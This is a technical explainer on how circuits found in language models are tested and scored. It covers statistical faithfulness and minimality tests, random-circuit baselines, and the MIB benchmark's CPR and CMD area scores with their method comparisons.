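The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. If Δ is the circuit's task score minus the model's, the null is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, the null hypothesis of equivalence allows the circuit to beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. Its comparison distribution is binomial, with a 60% chance of a win on each prompt, the highest the null allows. Rejection means that the circuit and the model are unlikely to be equivalent.

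This test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 3 logits above the model on half of the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass, while one that scores 0.01 below on every prompt would fail if there were enough prompts. The test also can't handle a perfect copy of the model, which always ties and so never scores higher.

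The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model, its complement. If the circuit performs all of the computation for the task, the complement's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. This independence is the null hypothesis. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is close to zero for unrelated quantities and can also detect nonlinear relationships.

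To build the comparison distribution, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the model's scores among the prompts, which breaks any link with the complement's scores, and recompute HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real pairing. Rejection means that the complement still has some information relevant to the task. That information may be trivial. For example, if both the model and the complement favour common names, their scores will be related even if the complement can't do IOI.

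### The minimality test, step by step

Wang and colleagues' minimality score used a fixed threshold of 1%. Shi and colleagues instead test whether removing an edge has a larger effect than removing one that should be irrelevant. They can't take irrelevant edges from the circuit, because the test is meant to find those, so they add some to it.

1. Remove one edge e from the circuit and measure δ(e), the average absolute change in the task score over all prompts.
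2. Return to the original circuit and add a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one new edge. The result is an "inflated" circuit.
3. Remove one of the new edges at random from the inflated circuit and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get a comparison distribution of 1,000 changes, or 10,000 for IOI and Greater-Than.
5. Count how many of these changes are smaller than δ(e). This share is the statistic.

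The null is that the edge matters more than most of the added ones:

P(δ(e) > δ(added edge)) > 0.9

A binomial test gives the p-value, and rejecting the null hypothesis means that e is unnecessary. This standard is demanding because, with 1,000 added edges, even an edge that matters more than 85% of them do counts as unnecessary.

The researchers repeat the test for every edge and judge the whole circuit non-minimal after even one rejection. Because running many tests makes a false alarm more likely, they divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges tested (the Bonferroni correction).

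The test's weak point is its assumption that the added paths are irrelevant. If a random path supplies something the circuit was missing, removing it has a large effect, and useful edges may look unnecessary by comparison. An edge with a tiny effect can pass the test if the added paths do almost nothing.

### Comparing the circuit with random circuits

The looser tests each use 100 random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each circuit by following random paths from input to output until it has a chosen number of edges, so every circuit is connected.

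The sufficiency test compares faithfulness, measured here by the squared difference between the circuit's and the model's task scores. For a candidate circuit C and a random circuit R, the null in Shi and colleagues' conference version is

P(C is more faithful than R) ≤ 0.9

The test calculates the share of random circuits of a given size that circuit C beats on faithfulness, and compares it with a binomial distribution in which C has a 90% chance of beating each one. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that C is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of that size.

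The partial necessity test applies the same approach to removal. Its null hypothesis is that removing C does more damage than removing a random circuit R at most 90% of the time. The test statistic is the share of random circuits whose removal does less damage than removing C, assessed with the same binomial comparison. Rejecting the null means that C is unusually important to the model. The random circuits can come from C's complement or from the whole model. Drawing from the whole model makes the test harder to pass, because a random circuit may contain some of C's edges.

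### What a larger sample does

More data makes the strict tests harder to pass. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 30% of prompts, which is outside the range the equivalence test allows. With 6 wins in 20 prompts, the p-value is about 0.26 and the circuit passes, but with 60 wins in 200, the p-value is about 0.002 and it fails.

A good circuit is more likely to pass the looser tests when it is compared with more random circuits. With 100 random circuits, a candidate has to beat at least 96 to pass, but with 10,000, beating 90.5% is enough. With fewer than 29, it can't pass even if it beats them all, because a circuit with a true win rate of 90% would beat them all more than 5% of the time.

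A pass on a strict test therefore means little unless we know roughly how likely the test was to detect a flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this for the equivalence and independence tests. A pass can also mean either rejecting the null hypothesis or, in the strict tests, retaining it, and the two are easy to mix up. The caption of their results table defines a tick as a rejected null, but the text treats ticks in the strict tests as passes.

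### Which circuits passed

The researchers tested six published circuits. Two belong to small transformers compiled from programs, including the one in Miller and colleagues' example, and the other four come from trained models. Induction is the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Model | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
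|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" | Compiled | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, no MLPs | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, no MLPs | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, since their outputs are identical to the model's. It is unclear whether the Docstring circuit is minimal, because the main text counts it as minimal but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones.

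The Induction circuit passes the independence test, but the test could easily have missed a weak relationship because the dataset has only 40 sequences. Induction has an HSIC of 0.001 and a p-value of 0.669. IOI and Docstring have the same HSIC to three decimals but p-values of 0.01, though HSIC values from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

The circuits that failed the minimality test contain many unnecessary edges. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, they could drop about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit without much change in faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

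All four circuits from trained models did well on sufficiency. The Docstring and Induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90%. Larger random circuits are a stricter baseline because they are more likely to contain the important edges.

Even so, a random 90% of edges is a weaker baseline than it sounds. If a task depended on 50 particular edges, a random 90% of all edges would include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Similarly, Shi and colleagues argue that under an ideal circuit hypothesis, a random circuit should match the candidate only as often as it contains the candidate. Their results roughly followed this pattern, more closely for Induction than for Docstring.

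In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from its complement. When the random circuits came from the whole model, only Docstring failed.

Tests with larger random circuits showed that, for IOI and Greater-Than, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting only the candidate circuit. This happened with resampling but not with zero ablation. One possible reason is that a fully corrupted model gives its ordinary answer to the corrupted prompt, while a mixture of clean and corrupted signals can push the score further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

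### Random edges are easy to beat

Many later papers report a simple random baseline. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies how models answer questions from a supplied passage. With a random circuit, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.045 in Vicuna, 0.07 in Phi-3 and 0.081 in Llama-3-8B.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 word-copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. By the logic of the sufficiency test, this is enough to conclude that each circuit, considered individually, beats at least 97% of such sets.

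The random edge sets didn't have to be connected, and scattered edges can hardly do anything. The circuit used to choose the search threshold in the largest model has 2.6% of the edges. If copying needed just three particular edges in a row, a random set of that size would contain all three about once in 57,000 draws. Even choosing edges by importance may not produce a working circuit. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges recovered only 2–15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that ranking edges separately can leave them disconnected.

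A circuit that beats this baseline performs better than random sets of edges of the same size, but it can still be inaccurate, as the smallest model's circuits are even though they beat every random set.

Seth and colleagues include random subgraphs of equal size in CircuitKIT, along with components chosen for their large weights. They report how far the circuit is above the random average in standard deviations:

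z = (circuit's metric − random average) / standard deviation of the random circuits

A weak circuit can have a high z-score. If random circuits have a mean logit difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 has a z-score of 10, even if the full model's logit difference is 4. The z-score is therefore useful only alongside the faithfulness score.

The same problem arises when researchers compare circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took edges that appeared only in circuits for words of one frequency range and added them to a core shared by all the circuits. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on words from the same range and 73.3 points on other words. The 2.3-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but far too small to suggest that the edges are specialized for one range. Adding equally many random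 edges to the same core raised accuracy by only 1 point. This random baseline is more informative because the edges are added to a working circuit.

### Stronger controls

The easiest way for a circuit to beat random circuits is to be connected when they are not. Shi and colleagues remove this advantage by requiring the random circuits to be connected too. Edited copies of the circuit, like those Geng and colleagues made, are an even closer comparison. Most of their lightly edited IOI circuits scored better than the original under mean ablation, so a circuit can be much better than a random one without being the best among similar circuits.

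Whatever the control, researchers have to compare circuits at each size separately. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two reasonable analyses of the same behaviour support different claims about where in the model it occurs. With size held fixed, discovered circuits disagreed in 27% of pairs and random ones in 42%. When all sizes were pooled, the rates were 73% and 68%, so discovered circuits appeared less stable than random ones. This happened because a random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the graph, so large random circuits all support the same claim.

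Another control tests the discovery method instead of the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. If a method finds an equally convincing circuit in a random network, its result on the trained one is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The paper describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing version of this approach, but calls beating a random network a low bar and suggests alternatives, including partly trained models.

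A circuit for a different task is a stricter control than random components, because the model uses the components in that circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran both controls on six tasks in five models. Their random control has the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. Matching both counts matters because removing an MLP usually does more damage than removing a head. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit clearly hurt accuracy more than removing the random components.

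Comparing circuits across tasks gave very different results. For EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. For circuits found with RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing a circuit does more damage than removing random components mainly because circuits contain parts, especially MLPs, that matter for many tasks.

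Two features of the experiment make a small difference more likely. The six tasks include the easy and hard versions of the same science quiz, whose circuits should overlap. Also, if removing either circuit leaves the model unable to answer anything, the two drops will be equal even if the circuits differ. Li and Subramani got similar results with mean ablation, which is less disruptive than the zero ablation in their main experiments.

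Circuits made of individual MLP neurons passed the harder control, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt, so a circuit for the whole task leaves out most of what the method finds on any one prompt.

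## Faithfulness curves and the area under them

Most discovery methods rank a model's edges and leave the researcher to decide how many to keep, so a single circuit from each is a poor basis for comparing two methods. Every method succeeds with enough edges, because the whole model has a normalized faithfulness of exactly 1. Any comparison therefore has to account for circuit size.

One option is to fix a level of faithfulness and see which method reaches it with the fewest edges. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85%. *GKnow* (2026), which studies gender bias and factual knowledge of gender in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, uses 80% and tests circuit sizes in steps of 10,000 edges. There is no principled reason to prefer either level. A circuit can also pass the threshold without being the best one for its task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes was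 more faithful on a pronoun-based task than the circuit found for that task.

The faithfulness level at which circuit sizes are compared can change the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the IOI circuits of a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one. At 85% faithfulness, the two need the same number of edges. Beyond that, the normal model's curve flattens, so it needs a much larger circuit to get close to 1. Yet the normal model has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 to 0.60, because its circuits are more faithful at sizes of roughly 64 to 512 edges. Two discovery methods could produce the same pair of curves. Comparing faithfulness at a fixed size has the same problem, because when curves cross, the winner depends on the size chosen.

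### From a ranking to a curve

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, measures faithfulness at several sizes and summarizes the resulting curve. The procedure has five steps.

1. The discovery method gives every component an importance score, using training prompts.
2. For each of ten sizes, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring components, up to a share k of the model. The sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model, so k runs from 0.001 to 1.
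3. Each circuit runs on separate test prompts, with activations from the corrupted prompt everywhere outside it.
4. The average logit differences give the normalized faithfulness f, with the fully ablated model at 0 and the full model at 1.
5. The researcher plots f against k and joins the points with straight lines.

Only nine of the points require an experiment, because the tenth circuit is the whole model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on MIB in which teams could submit either nine circuits or one set of scores, from which the organizers built circuits of the nine sizes. Teams that submitted nine circuits could leave edges of a smaller circuit out of a larger one. In GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit can have 32 edges and the ninth 16,245.

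Keeping the top edges may leave some of them disconnected. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes MIB's solution, a greedy procedure that works backwards from the logits. It adds the highest-ranked edges that feed the components already selected, then prunes whatever remains unconnected.

### One axis for nodes, edges and neurons

Some methods select edges, others select whole nodes or single neurons. To put them on the same axis, MIB converts every circuit into a weighted edge count:

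|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over all edges (u, v) in the circuit. N_u is the set of neurons in node u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. A node's neurons are the dimensions of its output vector. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of u's output, and as a fraction if it keeps only some dimensions. Selecting a node counts as selecting all of its outgoing edges. Dividing the sum by the number of edges in the model gives k.

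Head 0.1 of GPT-2 small, one of the duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, is an example of this for node circuits. Its output goes to the MLP in its own layer, to the logits, and to 37 receivers in each of the 11 later layers (three for each of the 12 heads and one for the MLP). The head therefore has 2 + 11 × 37 = 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the model's 32,491.

| What the circuit keeps of head 0.1 | Weighted edge count |
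|---|---|
| Three outgoing edges | 3 |
| 100 of its 768 output dimensions, to all receivers | 53 |
| The whole node | 409 |

Any node circuit that includes this head is too large for the four smallest sizes. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit account for 3,641 edges, or 11.2% of the model. With the input node and the 12 MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running in all their tests, the total is 6,540 edges, or 20.1%. That is just over the limit for k = 0.2, so the circuit would first fit at k = 0.5. The IOI circuit that ACDC found has 402 edges, or 1.2% of the model.

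The conversion is fair in that a node circuit leaves all those connections uncorrupted. But it doesn't measure how much a person has to read, and a list of 26 heads is easier to study than a list of 402 edges. A node method can therefore score worse than an edge method even if it identifies the important heads equally well.

### CPR and CMD

MIB summarizes the curve with two areas. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write them as integrals over circuit size, where C_k is the circuit of size k:

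CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, which suits the goal of finding circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, which suits the goal of finding circuits that copy the model. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match at every circuit size.

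Wu and Barez point out that their per-question score, NDF, uses the same deviation from 1 as CMD. Unlike NDF, CMD does not cap this deviation, so one badly wrong circuit can dominate the CMD score.

Since f is known at only ten sizes, Edin and colleagues approximate the areas with the trapezoid rule. It treats the curve as a straight line between neighbouring sizes a and b, so the area over that stretch is

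(b − a) × (f(a) + f(b)) / 2

CMD uses |1 − f| instead of f. The table shows an example curve with invented values. Faithfulness rises from 0 at the smallest size to 1.00 at k = 0.2, overshoots to 1.20 at k = 0.5, and returns to 1.00 for the whole model.

| Stretch of k | Width | f at the two ends | Area for CPR | Area for CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 |
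| 0.002–0.005 | 0.003 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.00045 | 0.00255 |
| 0.005–0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 0.01–0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.00400 | 0.00600 |
| 0.02–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.01800 | 0.01200 |
| 0.05–0.1 | 0.05 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.04000 | 0.01000 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.09500 | 0.00500 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 0.3 | 1.00, 1.20 | 0.33000 | 0.03000 |
| 0.5–1 | 0.5 | 1.20, 1.00 | 0.55000 | 0.05000 |
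| Total | 0.999 | | 1.03875 | 0.12025 |

So CPR is about 1.04 and CMD about 0.12. If the circuit at k = 0.5 scored 0.80 instead of 1.20, CMD would stay the same and CPR would fall to 0.88. If it scored 1.00, CPR would be 0.96 and CMD would improve to 0.04.

### When the two scores carry the same information

Below 1, the distance from the curve to 1 is simply 1 − f. Above 1, it is f − 1, which equals (1 − f) + 2(f − 1). Both cases fit into one formula:

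|1 − f| = 1 − f + 2 × max(f − 1, 0)

Integrating each term over k gives

CMD = 1 − CPR + 2A

where A is the area between the curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1. Because the smallest circuit has k = 0.001, the trapezoid rule covers a width of 0.999 rather than 1, so the first term is really 0.999. In the example, A is 0.030 + 0.050 = 0.080, and 0.999 − 1.03875 + 0.160 = 0.12025, as in the table.

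If a curve never exceeds 1, A is zero and CMD is 0.999 − CPR. The two scores then rank methods identically, so reporting both adds no information. They differ only in how they treat overshoot, which raises both by the same amount and so improves CPR but worsens CMD.

The identity also lets readers calculate a curve's overshoot, A, from its CPR and CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* reports two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, with attention heads as the components. In the first, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour. Its CPR is 0.94 and its CMD is 0.06, which sum to 1, so A is about zero. The second curve stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the heads, then overshoots. Its CPR is 1.01 and its CMD is 0.05, so A is about 0.03 and the area missing below 1 is about 0.02.

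The late curve does better on both scores, mainly because its failure at the smallest sizes has little effect, while the early curve loses 0.06 by falling slightly short over a much longer stretch of the axis. Overshoot matters less, since the late curve's CPR would still be about 0.98 without it.

This calculation works only if both scores come from the same curve, and in MIB they usually don't. Nikankin and colleagues explain that the benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, but by the absolute value of those scores for CMD. Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for one version of EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. A single curve with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 2.2, so the two numbers must come from different sequences of circuits.

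Edin and colleagues object to the ranking for CMD because it can penalize a method for correctly identifying harmful components. Such components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower f. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, where a few strong harmful edges may outweigh the helpful edges selected so far. It matters less once the circuit is large enough to include the weaker helpful edges that offset the harmful ones in the full model.

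### How much each size counts

The axis is linear, but the circuit sizes are not evenly spaced. The range from 0.5 to 1 takes up half of the axis, and everything below 0.1 a tenth. *Slaying the Hydra* notes that on a linear axis, going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, and uses a logarithmic axis instead.

The trapezoid rule gives each measured circuit a weight equal to half the combined width of the intervals on either side. CPR is the sum of each f times its weight, and CMD is the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f.

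| k | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.002 | 64 | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 162 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 324 | 0.0075 |
| 0.02 | 649 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1,624 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 3,249 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 6,498 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 16,245 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 32,491 | 0.25 |

The five smallest circuits have a combined weight of 0.034, and they are the only ones a person could plausibly study edge by edge. The circuit with half of the model's edges has a weight of 0.4. In the invented example, making the five smallest circuits perfectly faithful would raise CPR by 0.021, while the overshoot at k = 0.5 adds 0.080.

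The last row is the whole model, which always has f = 1, so every method gets 0.25 towards its CPR however it ranks the edges. If the other nine circuits all scored 0, CPR would be 0.25 and CMD 0.749. Random rankings come close to this. Edin and colleagues report CPRs of 0.25 to 0.32 for them, depending on the model and task, and Arad and colleagues report CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75. A CPR of 0.3 is therefore close to that of a random ranking, and doesn't mean that the circuits recover 30% of the behaviour.

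The grid has no size between 0.5 and 1, so the area over half of the axis depends on one measured circuit and one fixed value. A curve could peak at k = 0.7 without affecting either score. A smaller error occurs when the curve crosses 1 between two measured sizes. Suppose f is 0.9 at k = 0.2 and 1.1 at k = 0.5. The straight line between these points crosses 1 halfway, forming two triangles with a total area of 0.015. Applying the trapezoid rule to |1 − f|, which is 0.1 at both ends, gives 0.030.

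### Why a curve can fall

A faithfulness curve need not be monotonic. If the ranking puts helpful edges first, f may rise well above 1, but it must then fall as the harmful edges enter, because the curve always ends at 1. If the ranking uses absolute size, helpful and harmful edges are mixed in the order, and the curve can rise and fall repeatedly.

A curve can also stay flat and then jump, because a disconnected edge or a lone input to an AND gate has no effect until the circuit gains the missing edges. With only ten circuit sizes measured, the straight lines between points don't show exactly where the jump happens.

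Curves for single prompts are even less regular. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* explains this by treating the model and the circuit as two functions of the input. A circuit with ten edges may compute a very different function from the model's and still happen to give the same output on one prompt. Adding edges can then move that output away from the model's, even if the circuit's function gets closer to the model's overall. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of such coincidences.

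For single prompts, the paper proposes a "pessimistic" score that can only improve as the circuit grows, on the grounds that more edges mean a more fully developed algorithm. This is often reasonable, but it fails when two components cancel each other in the full model. A circuit with only one of them is further from the model's computation than a circuit with neither.

### No known best score

A CMD of 0 would require a circuit with 0.1% of the edges to match the model exactly, which may be impossible. Suppose a behaviour needs at least 2% of the edges, smaller circuits score 0, and every circuit from 2% up is perfect. The lowest possible CMD is then 0.014, the sum of the weights of the four smaller sizes. If the behaviour needs 5% instead, the minimum is 0.034. A CMD of 0.04 would be almost three times the minimum in the first case but close to it in the second. Nobody knows which case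 applies to a given behaviour in a trained model.

CPR has no obvious upper limit, because f can rise as far above 1 as the model's harmful components allow. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.6 for the standard greedy procedure on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. The whole model contributes only 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 7. This shows how strongly other parts of Gemma suppress the right answer when it runs normally, but not whether another ranking could achieve a higher CPR.

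Finding the best possible curve would mean finding the best circuit at every size, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Nikankin and colleagues solved the easier problem of finding the connected set of edges with the highest total EAP-IG score at each size. They used integer linear programming, whereas the greedy procedure makes only locally good choices. On the validation prompts for six combinations of model and task, this improved CMD in three and worsened it in the other three, and it improved CPR in only two. The sets with the highest total scores were therefore often not the most faithful, which the researchers attribute to a gap between the edges' estimated and true importance.

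## What the area scores reward when methods are compared

The largest set of CPR and CMD scores comes from MIB, the benchmark that introduced both. Mueller and colleagues scored ten discovery methods and variants on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, school science questions (ARC), and multiple-choice questions whose prompt already contains the answer, such as the colour of a box (MCQA). Other teams have since tested their methods on MIB, and a method's rank often depends on which summary score is used.

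### The first MIB results

The table gives CMD for some of the methods (lower is better). UGS (uniform gradient sampling) uses gradient descent to find a mask over the edges that preserves the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. The search used activations from the corrupted prompt except where the table names another ablation. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

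| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | MCQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
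| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

EAP-IG did best on average, but on the harder ARC questions in Llama, plain EAP did better, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22 for EAP-IG. The node methods did badly partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a small circuit has room for very few nodes.

Exact activation patching measures the effect of each edge directly, while EAP only estimates it. Surprisingly, the exact method scores worse on IOI in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.15 for EAP. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, so they had to use fewer prompts. It also measures each edge with all the others intact, whereas the benchmark ablates most of the model at once.

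An example from Edin and colleagues shows how an exact measurement can mislead. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Ablating the attention score for one position makes softmax move the weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Each score therefore has a measured effect of zero, even though ablating both would change the output. Using more prompts wouldn't help, because ablating either score alone does have zero effect.

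Interactions like this can't be the whole explanation, since UGS evaluates many edges together and still does worse than EAP on MCQA in Qwen. MCQA has only 110 training questions, which may be too few for UGS to learn a value for every edge.

Circuits found with corrupted-prompt activations beat those found with mean or optimal ablation in every column of the table. MIB also grades circuits with corrupted-prompt activations, so the search measures each edge under nearly the same conditions as the test. Pairing prompts also helps, because the difference between a clean prompt and its corrupted copy isolates the distinction that the task metric measures. The ranking might change if MIB used mean ablation instead.

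### CPR gives a different order

EAP-IG also has the best average CPR among the original methods, but the order below it changes. The clearest case is MCQA in Llama, where Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 1.87 for node attribution patching with integrated gradients, 1.05 for EAP-IG and 1.00 for EAP. However, the node method's CMD of 0.33 is more than twice EAP-IG's. A CPR of 1.87 requires an area of at least 0.87 above the line at 1, so the node method's circuits must greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer at some sizes.

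UGS shows the opposite pattern. On IOI it has a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen, about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues give its CPRs as 0.97 and 0.98, much lower than EAP-IG's 1.85 and 1.63. A curve that rises early and never overshoots should give a CPR and a CMD that sum to about 1, as they do here. UGS trains its mask to preserve the model's behaviour, so its training does not reward leaving out the harmful edges, and its low CPR is not a defect for someone who wants a copy of the model.

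### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues scored them on a private test set. The table gives CPR, with CMD in brackets.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 1.85 (0.03) | 1.63 (0.02) | 1.16 (0.08) |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 (0.02) | 1.88 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.07) |
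| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 (0.03) | 1.71 (0.02) | 1.16 (0.07) |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 (0.03) | 1.88 (0.02) | 1.19 (0.04) |
| Filtered and optimized edges | 1.89 (0.02) | 1.71 (0.01) | 1.04 (0.08) |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.57) | 0.45 (–) |

Mondorf and colleagues entered the three ensembles. The parallel one averages each edge's scores from EAP and two forms of EAP-IG, one that blends the inputs and one that blends the activations. The sequential one starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores and refines them by gradient descent. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores and has the best or joint-best CPR in every column. But averaging does not always improve CPR, since on MCQA the parallel ensemble scores well below EAP-IG alone.

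The filtered method, by Nikankin and colleagues, has three parts, one of which is their search for the highest-scoring connected circuit. The other two deal with the sign of an edge's score. An edge can seem helpful on one sample of prompts and harmful on another, so they resampled the training data repeatedly and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and chose the rest by absolute score. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges works like regularization, which constrains a method so that it doesn't fit the quirks of its training data.

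Brunello and colleagues' isolating path effects method scores whole paths from the input to the output. It does very well on GPT-2 small but badly on IOI in Qwen, and its CMD for arithmetic in Llama is 0.54. The number of paths grows so quickly with depth that the search may cover too few of them in a larger model.

Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which overstates the path method's results. The description also doesn't account for the filtered method's result on MCQA in Llama, where its CMD is worse than EAP-IG's (0.45 to 0.14), though its CPR is better (1.22 to 1.05).

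The main lessons, that it helps to combine methods and drop unstable edges, are plausible but rest on few comparisons. The ensembles have scores for only the three combinations in the table. On IOI, the differences in CMD are close to the rounding error. Most of the good methods score between 0.01 and 0.03. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so the methods at 0.02 may already be about as good as possible.

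### Results from 2026

In a 2026 version of their paper, Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on MIB's circuit track for GIM (gradient interaction modifications), which changes how EAP computes its gradients. The main change addresses the attention problem described above. If z is the output logit, a_j the attention score for position j, s_j the resulting attention weight, and g_j the effect of that weight on z, then

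∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where the sum runs over the other positions k. When the positions with large weights all carry the same information, their g values are equal and the differences vanish. The gradient is then near zero for exactly the scores that matter. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads some weight to positions with different information and so keeps the gradient from vanishing. It makes two smaller changes as well, treating the scale factor in layer normalization as a constant and halving gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

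Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the whole ranking by gradient descent instead. In their method, MAttr, every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random budget k, with every size equally likely, and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

α = σ(s + c_k)

Here s is the component's score, σ is the sigmoid function, and c_k is a constant that makes all the weights add up to k. The model then runs with each component's output set to α times its current value plus (1 − α) times its value on the corrupted prompt, and the optimizer adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. After training, the scores give a single ranking of the components, from which the researcher can take a circuit of any size.

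MAttr entered MIB's public leaderboard in first place. Its edge version has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and leads on every combination of model and task. When Arora and colleagues ranked nodes instead of edges, MAttr averaged 2.06 on the validation set and GIM averaged 1.31.

MAttr's training target explains much of this lead. MAttr draws every budget with equal probability, so it weights all circuit sizes equally, as CPR does, and it optimizes for a higher logit difference, on which CPR depends. Apart from the fractional weights and the normalization, MAttr maximizes CPR directly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its edge circuits reach a CPR of 10.59, so the circuits smaller than the whole model have a weighted average faithfulness of about 14, which makes them very poor copies of the model.

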